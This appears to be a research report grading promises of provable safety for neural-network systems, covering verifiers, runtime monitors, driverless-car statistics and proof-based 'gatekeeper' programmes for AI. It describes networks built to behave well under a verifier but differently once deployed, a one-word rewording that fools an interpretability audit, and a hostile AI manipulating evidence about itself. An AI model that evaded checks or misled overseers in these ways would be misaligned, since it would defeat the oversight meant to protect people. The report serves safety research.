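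In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) constructed networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic on the machine running them. Such a network can behave well under the verifier's assumptions but differently once deployed. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. The attack requires someone to build the network maliciously, so it provides little evidence about how often a network built in good faith would fail. But it matters to anyone verifying a network supplied by an untrusted party.

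The competition's organisers changed their rules in 2026 because of a related problem. They had previously accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated limits, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. A counterexample must now meet the input limits exactly. If the network's output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its counterexample no longer counts against another tool's proof. The organisers run the network with one fixed version of the software and acknowledge that borderline cases could give different results elsewhere.

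### An aircraft that steers by camera

A proof about a network's labels doesn't cover what the vehicle does with them. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) attempted a proof about a whole system. (This is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of Reluplex.) In a flight simulator, a Cessna taxis down a runway at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. A network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading is off. A fixed formula then turns these two estimates into a steering angle.

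The specification followed the approach that Seshia and colleagues had recommended. It required the aircraft never to leave the runway and to move towards the centre. Both requirements are defined in terms of the aircraft's position rather than images.

The proof, however, needed a model of what the camera would see at each position. The system reduced each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels, but that still left far too many possible images to check. Almost all of them look nothing like a runway, and the researchers could not specify which ones do. They therefore trained a second network, a generator, on 10,000 simulated pictures. It produces an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two further numbers that represent other variation, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. Joining the generator to the original network gave a combined network with four inputs instead of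 128.

The rest of the method resembles the other proofs in this report. The researchers divided all combinations of position and heading into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier found the largest and smallest steering angles the combined network could produce. The researchers then used the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft might reach next, though over-approximation also added some cells it could not reach.

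They proved that if the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably straight heading, it stays on the runway. If it starts within 10 degrees of straight, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there. The analysis was inconclusive for some cells near the edge where the aircraft was pointing outwards, probably because it had no room left to turn.

All of this holds only for images that the generator can produce. The researchers acknowledged this limitation and measured it by finding the closest generated image to each of the 10,000 training pictures. Most of the matches were close but not identical, so strictly speaking the theorem does not cover most of the pictures used to train the generator. Those pictures came from one 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, and the researchers left other weather and other times of day to future work.

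The cells and steering angles cover everything the modelled aircraft might do, but the image generator is not a sound over-approximation of the camera, because it has only learned to approximate the images the camera might deliver. If it leaves out a skid mark that confuses the network, the aircraft may still leave the runway even though the proof is valid.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists other simplifications forced by the limits of computation. The researchers simplified the original images, which were in colour and measured 200 by 360 pixels, and replaced their first generator with a smaller imitation that the verifier could handle.

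Faster tools have since removed much of that pressure. In the 2026 competition, nine tools answered all 60 questions about a version of this combined network. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) applies a new kind of learned image model to the same taxiing problem and to a car that must brake before an obstacle. It compares the model's images with real ones held back from training. This comparison can show that one image model is better than another, but it is still a test on samples, so someone has to judge whether the model covers the images that matter.

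### Proofs about parts of language models

Language models are much larger than any of these networks. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, about 2,900 times as many as VGGNet-16, and some later open models have a trillion. The internal operations of language models are also harder to bound than ReLUs. The vision transformers in the competition had at most 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, because their designers had shrunk them to make verification possible.

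Specifying correct behavior is at least as hard for text as for images, since nobody has a formula for an honest or harmless answer. Researchers have therefore proved narrower statements. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of a few numbers, a task with an exact specification. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, they proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 such models, using 102 proof strategies.

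A brute-force proof would run the model on every possible input, which soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer. The researchers shortened their proofs by working out how the model solves the task, and found that a better understanding gave tighter bounds. Their main obstacle was the small, patternless errors left over when a proof summarises part of a network. The proof has to allow for the worst case of each error, and these allowances add up even if the errors mostly cancel out in practice. Larger models have more parts to summarise, so this is a serious problem for scaling the method up.

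Work in 2026 moved on to GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) substitutes a symbolic program for a small circuit in the model that handles quotation marks. An automatic solver then verified the circuit's behaviour on 1,280 prompts. Running the model on so few prompts would also show its answers, so the proof is most useful for establishing other properties, such as robustness to small changes in the model's internal values. The result applies to the altered model, not to the original GPT-2.

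In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used verification to check a tool that safety auditors might rely on. Researchers often interpret a language model by training a simpler stand-in for one of its layers and reading the labels of the stand-in's active features. In one example, the features for a request about growing a pathogen concerned dangerous microbes. Replacing one word with a synonym changed the leading features to ones about workplace culture, so an auditor who read only the labels would have let the request through.

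Researchers computed a proved upper limit on how far the output of a stand-in for a neural network layer can differ from the real layer's output when someone rewords a sentence. In GPT-2, the gap was substantial in every layer and grew in the later ones. Training one stand-in with verification in mind cut the proved limit by about 90%, but the proof could still guarantee for only two or three of the 20 most active features that they would survive rewording. GPT-2 itself may be part of the cause, since swapping in a single synonym changed its predicted next word for 21% of sentences. The verifiers could not handle the full model, so the researchers treated each layer separately and built its range of inputs from examples instead of deriving it from the preceding layers.

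*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers the whole of GPT-2. It examines whether the model's predicted next token (a word or part of one) stays the same when the numbers representing the prompt change slightly. For changes up to one small size, the method certified 54% of 50 samples. But its error estimates include a safety multiplier, and at the original value of 1.5, tests contradicted some of the certificates. Raising the multiplier to 2 removed the contradictions and lowered the share to 40%. The researchers chose 2 because no test had yet contradicted it, so the certificates are careful empirical evidence, not formal guarantees.

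### Grades by type of property

Because the promise covered such different properties, it needs several grades:

| Property | Grade |
|---|---|
| Rules for a small network whose inputs are physical quantities | *Demonstrated*, on prototype networks for aircraft |
| Local robustness | *Demonstrated*, on networks with up to 138 million parameters, leaving aside rounding errors |
| Safe movement of a vehicle that steers by camera | *Demonstrated* for generated images, *not delivered* for a real camera |
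| Correct recognition of pedestrians or other everyday objects | *Not delivered* |
| Behaviour of a language model | *Demonstrated* for small transformers and for isolated or altered parts of GPT-2, *not delivered* for a current model |

None of this work names a product or service that relies on such a proof, and Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem. The first use will most likely be a network with meaningful inputs and a narrow task. For example, Collins Aerospace contributed three networks to the competition that predict how long an aircraft component will last. Several tools answered all 62 questions about these networks, which include whether the prediction moves in the right direction as a sensor reading changes. If an aviation authority accepted such a proof for a component in service, the first row of the table would move up to *in use*.

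## Monitors, backup controllers and road statistics

The last of the seven promises was a run-time monitor that hands control to a simple backup when a complex controller, such as a neural network, is about to act unsafely. This scaled back the original ambition, because the proof no longer covers the complex controller, but engineers can retrain or replace that controller without repeating the proof.

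In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) add that the proof gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex. They also warn that a monitor is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

The standard design, the Simplex architecture, has three parts. The main controller does the work, and nobody has verified it. It may be a neural network or a human pilot. The backup controller does something simple, such as braking to a stop, and engineers prove that it is safe. A decision module, also verified, chooses between them many times a second:

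1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module works out where the machine would be after that command, and whether the backup could still keep it safe from there.
3. If the backup could, the machine carries out the command. If not, the backup takes over.

Current proposals for provably safe AI give a similar role to a component called a gatekeeper.

The second step is the difficult one, because a machine that has not yet crashed may already be unable to avoid crashing. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 mph two feet from a wall. A monitor that checked only for contact with the wall would raise no alarm. The decision module therefore has to keep the car within the smaller set of states from which the backup can keep it from ever hitting the wall. This is an invariant like the one in Platzer's stoplight proof. His test for whether the car has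 room to accelerate is a Simplex switching rule with the brakes as the backup.

The module must switch to the backup controller early enough to prevent a crash, but if it switches too early, the backup does most of the driving and there is little point in building the main controller.

### Checking a plan instead of a controller

According to Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, engineers have no direct way to create a provably safe backup controller when the equations of motion are nonlinear. Their design does not require a verified backup. The backup proposes a plan that begins with the main controller's command, and the decision module checks that one plan by simulating it.

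Suppose the car from the stoplight proof is travelling at 20 m/s, 43 metres from the line. It can brake at 5 m/s² and receives a new command every tenth of a second. The main controller proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². The backup controller adds braking to a stop after that command, and in simulation the car stops after about 42.8 metres, short of the line. The module therefore stores this plan and carries out its first command.

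A tenth of a second later the car is 41 metres from the line, and the main controller issues another command to accelerate. The new plan would need about 43.6 metres to stop the car, so the module rejects it and follows the rest of the old plan, which is to brake. The car stops about 20 centimetres short of the line.

The module checks only the period the plan covers, but the guarantee has no time limit because each plan must end with a command that the machine can repeat forever without danger, such as holding the brakes on. Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so their plans might end with each one flying in its own circle, well clear of the others.

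The safety proof is a short induction. The machine starts with a safe plan, and the module replaces a plan only with another safe one, so it always has a safe plan to follow. This holds even if both controllers are faulty or fail to answer in time. A module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy the theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also proved that the main controller always keeps control if it never proposes anything unrecoverable and the other two parts work as well as possible.

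In a simulated test of the design, 15 F-16s had to cross a circle at the same time. When neural networks flew the aircraft without a decision module, two aircraft collided. With the module, all 15 crossed and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart, moving in a pattern like a roundabout. The networks still gave unsafe commands at times, but the module did not carry them out.

If wind or other disturbances matter, the module has to calculate every state the aircraft might reach, and do so quickly enough to be useful in flight.

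### Pulling up before the ground

The best evidence that such a design can work in service comes from fighter aircraft. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into the ground. A pilot may faint in a tight turn or lose track of which way is up. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at almost the last moment.

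Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, was shouting "two recover" for the third time when Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

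Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, while Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reported that the US Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system.

Auto GCAS had an unusually easy task. The ground does not move, engineers can map it in advance, and pulling up is nearly always an acceptable response. The main controller is a human pilot. The published case for the system rests on testing. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighters, cites 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. Auto GCAS shows that a monitor with a backup can save lives, but it is weak evidence about the value of proving such a system correct.

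Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew a monitor that does have a theorem behind it. Their software blends the pilot's command with a recovery manoeuvre instead of switching abruptly:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × recovery command

Well inside the limits, λ is 0 and the pilot has full control, but λ rises towards 1 as the aircraft approaches a limit. The researchers installed the software on a modified F-16 and set limits on altitude, g-forces and where it could fly. In 14 scenarios over five flights, the aircraft stayed within all the limits, even when the pilot tried to break them.

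A hostile pilot is a demanding test, but a neural network can change its commands much faster than a person can, and nobody has shown from these flights that the software could handle such rapid changes.

### Monitors for weapons, physics, learning and traffic

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed an "ethical governor" for armed robots in the late 2000s. It would sit between the weapon and the program that selects targets. The robot could attack only if its orders required the attack and the attack broke none of the prohibitions that Arkin derived from the laws of war. The governor would then choose the weapon and firing position to limit harm to civilians. In one simulation, it stopped a drone from attacking fighters who had gathered in a cemetery.

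The rule about cemeteries is easy to apply once the robot has recognized a cemetery. Arkin's simulations supplied that kind of information, just as an "oracle" supplied it to Dennis and Fisher's ethical agents. In a real war, the hardest judgement is often whether a person is a fighter, and the governor has to rely on another part of the machine to make it.

The monitors that Platzer recommended for checking whether reality still fits a proved model come from ModelPlex, a method he developed with Stefan Mitsch. It derives a test from the model and applies it to measurements. If the model allows the observed change from one moment to the next, the safety theorem still applies. For example, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s should be travelling at 19.5 m/s after a tenth of a second. If the road is wet and the car brakes at only 3 m/s², it will be travelling at 19.7 m/s, and a sufficiently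 accurate speed sensor will reveal the mismatch.

By then it may be too late to stop before the light, and the backup cannot help because its proof relied on the same wrong braking figure. Such a monitor is most useful when the mismatch appears while there is still room to stop, or when engineers have designed the backup for much worse conditions than they assumed for the main controller.

Reinforcement learning needs monitors during training because a program that learns by trial and error will try dangerous things. Hobbs and colleagues note that researchers often call such a monitor a shield. One way to build a shield is to solve the kind of game used in synthesis, but keep every safe move instead of picking a single strategy. The learner can then choose among those moves. If a delivery robot is next to a staircase, the shield removes "forward" from its options and leaves the rest.

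The game needs a finite model, so state explosion is a problem for shields too. Removing a shield after training is also risky. If the shield always kept a robot from falling downstairs, and the robot lost no reward for trying, it has had no reason to learn to avoid the stairs.

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published formal rules for driverless cars in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The best-known rule sets the smallest safe gap behind another car:

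gap = vρ + Aρ²/2 + (v + Aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w the speed of the car in front. The car behind may accelerate at up to A for a response time ρ, then brakes at b or harder. The car in front may brake at up to B. The first three terms are the braking formula from the stoplight example, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, A = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the gap is about 40 metres. Raising b to 6 m/s² cuts it to 22 metres. A 40-metre gap might be too long for city traffic, where other drivers would keep moving into it, while a 22-metre gap would be unsafe for a car with poor brakes. The formula does not determine which value of b to use. RSS is meant to ensure that a car following its rules never causes a crash, but another driver can still hit that car.

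### When the monitor cannot see

All of these methods need information about the surroundings, so a distance rule cannot protect a pedestrian the car has failed to detect. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) criticize RSS and similar proposals on these grounds in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, since the checks use the same picture of the world as the system they check.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona detected a woman walking a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before hitting and killing her. Its software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then as a vehicle again, and kept changing its classification until just before the impact, so it never correctly predicted her path. A monitor that used these classifications to predict her path would have had the same problem.

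Bloomfield and Rushby separate machines by whether their monitors need learned perception. A monitor that checks whether a drone has stayed inside a fixed area can use an ordinary navigation system, but a monitor for a car in traffic usually needs learned perception. Engineers can sometimes make the task easier, for example by giving a driverless shuttle its own track instead of sending it down a shared street.

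Cars on shared streets can use two perception systems with different designs, sensors or training data. If each misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the failures are independent, both will miss the same person only once in 100 million. But independence is doubtful, because some scenes are hard for any system. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a 2023 accident in San Francisco, where a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her under a Cruise robotaxi. They doubt that any test set would have included such a case, and conclude that diverse perception gives only weak assurance.

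Their solution does not ask it to give more. They describe a car with three layers, modelled on the protection systems of nuclear power stations:

| Layer | How it perceives the road | Its part in the safety argument |
|---|---|---|
| Main driving system | Neural networks | Drives the car; nobody has to trust it |
| Safety system | Separate neural networks, perhaps with a simpler picture of the road | Makes emergencies rarer |
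| Emergency backup | Conventional software without machine learning | Carries the guarantee |

Suppose the main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency backup cannot recognise boxes, so it would brake hard at the last moment. The safety system, which treats the object as an unknown obstruction, can change lanes earlier and avoid the emergency stop.

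Bloomfield and Rushby also propose narrowing the conditions that each backup has to handle. One backup might use radar and emergency braking in slow traffic, while another looks further ahead on highways and controls the car's speed. A detector would recognise the current conditions and select the right backup. They call these narrow conditions micro-ODDs, after "operational design domain", the industry's term for the circumstances in which a vehicle may drive itself.

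The argument is sound but limited. It moves the burden of proof from a network nobody understands to software that engineers know how to verify. But conventional software has only a crude view of a street, and the backup's guarantee can cover only the hazards that the backup detects. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a US study needed 37 categories to classify accidents involving human drivers, and that in tests, existing automatic brakes did not help against side collisions at intersections. They describe themselves as "torn" between backups that engineers can verify but passengers may not tolerate, and better ones that nobody can verify. The detector that chooses between backups would also need verification. They think this task looks fairly simple, but they do not report having built such a detector.

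### Safety cases and 275 million miles

Companies put driverless taxis on the road without solving this problem. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, relies on a safety case instead of an overall proof. A safety case is a structured argument that the car is safe enough to release. Its top claim might be that the car poses no unreasonable risk, supported by claims about the car's sensors, brakes and behaviour at intersections. Tests, simulations or analysis would back each supporting claim. The evidence can include a formal proof but does not have to.

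Crash statistics provide a check on that argument after release. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for RAND, calculated how much driving this would take. Americans then suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If F is the chance of a death in any given mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that a car does at least as well as human drivers, that chance must fall to 5%:

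n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A car as deadly as human drivers would drive 275 million miles without a death only one time in twenty. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the distance needed for the same confidence would rise to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish their cars' safety by test driving before selling them.

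RAND's 2016 report "Driving to Safety" was right that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release, but fleets have since grown far beyond the 100 cars it assumed. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That is close to RAND's figure of 275 million, but RAND's figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo does not publish fatal crashes as a separate category. The company says it has not yet driven enough to compare its rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers.

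For less extreme outcomes the data are already strong. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, leaving out freeways:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

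In the first row, Waymo had about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The improvement is smallest in rear-end collisions, where Waymo had 88 injury crashes compared with an expected 169. At intersections it had 15, compared with an expected 404.

These are the company's own calculations, but it publishes the underlying data. An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund, had similar results. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco.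 In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study which found that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids.

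The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported one objection, that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are there to get hurt. Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. This probably makes the injury figures look somewhat better, but it cannot explain most of the difference, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%. Injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by 93%.

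These statistics have a great advantage over every proof described so far because they come from real cars on real streets rather than from a model. Their weakness is that they can only be collected after the fact, so somebody had to accept the risk of the first million miles without them. The figures also combine many versions of the software and provide little evidence about driving in snow, which is rare in Waymo's cities. A proof could in principle cover a new version before its first journey, but nobody knows how to write the model it would need.

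The public may also not accept driverless cars that are only as safe as human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, the former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even a tenfold reduction in Germany's road deaths would be "nowhere near good enough" for driverless cars.

### What aviation regulators accept

Airliners must meet a much stricter standard of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot establish that an airliner meets it, since a billion hours is about 115,000 years. By RAND's formula, Auto GCAS's 1,670 successful recoveries are only enough to conclude that it fails less than about once in 560 attempts, assuming the tests were typical of real emergencies.

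Regulators therefore also examine how engineers designed and built the software. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if examiners are 95% sure that a design contains no faults, a period of failure-free testing can support a prediction covering a period about ten times as long. But that confidence depends on understanding the design, and nobody understands a large trained network well enough.

Regulators have responded in stages. In 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap that separates systems whose training ends before they enter service from systems that keep learning in flight, which are harder to approve. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued guidance the same year for machine learning that assists a crew or works alongside it, and left more autonomous uses for later. In November 2025 it began consulting on more detailed specifications. Neither agency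 generally requires a formal proof about the network for approval. F3269-17, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, supports surrounding an unverified function with a verified monitor, which Hobbs and colleagues see as a near-term route to certification.

The design that pairs a monitor with a backup controller is *in use* in Auto GCAS, though the published evidence for that system is flight testing. Versions with a formal guarantee are *demonstrated*, in simulation for neural networks and in flight for a human pilot. ModelPlex, shields and formal distance rules are also *demonstrated*, and the distance rules would move up to *in use* if a car on sale verifiably depended on RSS. Arkin's governor is *demonstrated* in simulation as a filter on attacks, but a guarantee that an armed robot will obey the laws of war is *not delivered*. A verified monitor that protects people in ordinary traffic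 when a car's perception fails is also *not delivered*. Robotaxis are in daily service, but this does not raise any method's grade, because their safety cases and crash records are not formal guarantees.

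## What the current provable-safety programmes propose

Waymo could measure its crash rate by driving because a single crash does limited harm, but nobody can measure in the same way how often an AI system would help to start a pandemic. Partly for this reason, some researchers have returned to the idea of proving safety in advance, and since 2023 they have applied it to AI far more general than an autopilot. Their provable-safety programmes would let powerful AI act only where a checkable proof, or a proved limit on the risk, shows that the risk is acceptable.

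### Proof as the only route to control

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, who had already argued for proof in the 2010s, make the boldest proposal. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that training an AI to follow human preferences is not enough, because malicious people can run openly released models and a hostile AI can manipulate the evidence about itself. They propose relying on proof because no machine, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. People would not have to understand the proofs, since a simple program could check them. One existing proof checker has only about 300 lines of code.

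In one proposal's example, terrorists use an AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Under the proposed scheme, the design software would release only designs proved safe for humans, the computer chips would run only certified programs, and neither the DNA synthesis machine nor the drones would operate without a proof of safety. The attack could fail at any of these stages.

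The scheme relies on proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s in which a program arrives with a proof that it meets a specification. The receiving machine checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro would build the check into tamper-resistant hardware that runs only programs that pass. Some chips might also need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, so that a regulator could shut down an AI by withholding them.

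How hard this is depends on the specification. A modest rule for the DNA machine would be:

□ (synthesise(s) → ¬onList(s))

where *s* is the requested sequence and the list contains known pathogens. This is a statement about software and hardware, and engineers can prove the software part much as they prove that a program has no memory errors. However, a harmful sequence missing from the list would pass. To prove that a product is "safe for humans", someone would need a model of how molecules cause disease.

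Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to justify the word "only" in their title, *the only path to controllable AGI*. By this theorem, any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable AI may find. This is right in principle for a fully described computer with finitely many states, though the proof might be impossibly long. It is less convincing for a laboratory or a street, where a missing proof may mean only that the description is incomplete. For example, the electronic door lock has no safety proof without the assumption that the bolt moves only on command, yet the bolt may be sound.

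They also expected that the deployed programs would generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings looked "far too messy" to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and other AI systems would extract these and rewrite them as ordinary code. Existing proofs about parts of GPT-2 are still far from this kind of extraction and rewriting.

### World model, specification and verifier

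The next proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), set out a framework that left open how the AI itself is built. Seventeen researchers wrote it. Several had worked on the methods of the 2010s, including Sanjit Seshia, Stuart Russell and Clark Barrett, who helped to develop Reluplex. Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote it.

The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or some other quantitative assurance, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. These parts correspond to the model, specification and proof of the door lock. Dalrymple and colleagues trace the division to the General Problem Solver, a program from around 1960.

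Their main addition is a scale for each part, ordered by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative assurance |
| 1 | A black-box simulator trained on data | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Causal models that an AI generates and people test against known science | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard tests |
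| 3 | Causal models that human experts fully audit | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Partly randomised tests |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physics | Logic in which neural networks define some terms | Automated attacks that adapt to the AI's answers |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that an AI assembles from parts people have audited | The same, also using the AI's internal states |
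| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, looking first where failures seem likely |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | A proved upper limit on the chance of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

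"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" rates world models, safety specifications and verifiers on separate scales, and counts only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 as strong. A high level on one scale cannot make up for a low level on another. The proof about the taxiing Cessna, for example, had a verifier at about level 9, but its model of the camera images was a trained generator, which is level 1 on the world-model scale.

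Errors in the world model also accumulate. Suppose a proof covers *n* steps, and at each step the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that confidence in the real system should then be at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, confidence falls to about 37% after a thousand steps. A controller that makes ten decisions a second completes that many in under two minutes. To keep 99% confidence over the same period, ε must be no more than about one in 100,000. The formula is useful only if someone can justify the value of ε.

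Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things people might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the proof to cover them all. The Liverpool group did the same when it checked its cruise control against every combination of inputs. The drawback is that a robot that allows for everything a person could do may be so cautious that it can hardly move.

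### The gatekeeper

In this framework an AI cannot act on the world directly, because the verifier must approve every output. David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", turned the idea into a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, called the safeguard a gatekeeper and described roughly these steps:

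1. AI systems and human scientists write a mathematical model of the setting, such as an electricity grid. Experts review every change, as programmers review code.
2. The people affected deliberate about which risks are acceptable, and AI systems help to turn the result into a specification.
3. An AI trains a controller for the task, while another searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification.
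4. A small, verified program checks the proof. Only a controller that passes goes into service.

The proof must establish that, for every plausible starting condition C, the chance of an unsafe outcome is at most some figure p. One of Dalrymple's sample specifications, simplified, is:

P(someone is harmed who would not have been harmed if the AI had done nothing) < 1 in 10,000

This is more precise than "do no harm" because it counts only harm the AI causes. But an AI that does nothing satisfies it, so engineers need a separate requirement that the AI do its task, and Dalrymple's plan includes one. Someone must also define "harmed" in terms of the model.

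A controller that passes verification may still encounter conditions the model doesn't cover. Dalrymple therefore recommended monitoring incoming data for signs that the model is wrong. Dalrymple also named black-box Simplex, the design that kept 15 simulated F-16s apart, as one way to check commands during operation.

### What is new since the 2010s

Each part has a recognisable forerunner:

| Part | Forerunner | What has changed |
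|---|---|---|
| World model | Platzer's equations of motion, and the probability models that adaptive software updated as it ran | AI drafts the model, which may describe a power grid or an epidemic |
| Safety specification | Temporal-logic rules, such as 20 mph near a school | Limits on the probability of harm, compared with doing nothing |
| Verifier | KeYmaera X and other provers with a small trusted core | AI does most of the search for a proof |
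| Gatekeeper | The Simplex architecture and Arkin's ethical governor | It also decides whether a whole AI system may enter service |
| Proof-checking hardware | The secured vehicles of HACMS | The hardware needs a proof too |

The programmes add a more honest treatment of ignorance by distinguishing Bayesian uncertainty, where someone can assign probabilities, from Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can. In the earlier web-service example, 96% of requests had to succeed, and the first and third services had success rates of 0.99 and 0.995. Suppose the second service's rate is known only to lie between 0.97 and 0.985. The system's rate is then between 95.5% and 97.0%. The midpoint, 96.3%, would meet the requirement, but the guarantee fails because it has to hold in the worst case, where the rate is 95.5%.

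This approach is called imprecise probability. Parts of it are old. Platzer, for example, had already allowed a train's acceleration to vary within a range. A wider range makes a guarantee more believable but harder to obtain. In ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the theory teams have the larger aim of representing different kinds of uncertainty together and building sound over-approximations of many different domains.

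Using AI to write the world models is a bigger change. A language model can draft a simulation of a supply chain far faster than a team of engineers can. But a proof checker only detects errors in the proof, so if the AI's world model leaves out a way for a pipe to burst, the checker will still accept the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rely on human audits and comparison with data, and they name accuracy as a main difficulty of AI-written models.

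The domain is also much broader. Platzer's group needed a separate model for each kind of train brake. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include household robots that never harm anyone, medical diagnosis and climate stabilisation. They say these range from nearly practical to very ambitious, and recommend starting with tasks that are easy to specify.

### The £59 million test

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, with a budget of £59 million, became the main attempt to put the framework into practice. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis promised a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, where AI would outperform existing methods and full use would be worth billions of pounds. It divided the work into three areas, each meant to refute a common objection:

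| Area | Objection it was to refute | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for writing models and checking proofs | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Continues with more money |
| Machine learning | An AI that provably meets such a specification could not compete | ARIA cancelled the main phase |
| Applications | Nobody would use it | ARIA dropped the second phase for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity |

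Dalrymple also hoped to change how countries compete over AI. He argued that if experts agreed the gatekeeper route would take less than 15 years and yield more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI, it could become rational for rival developers to commit to it together.

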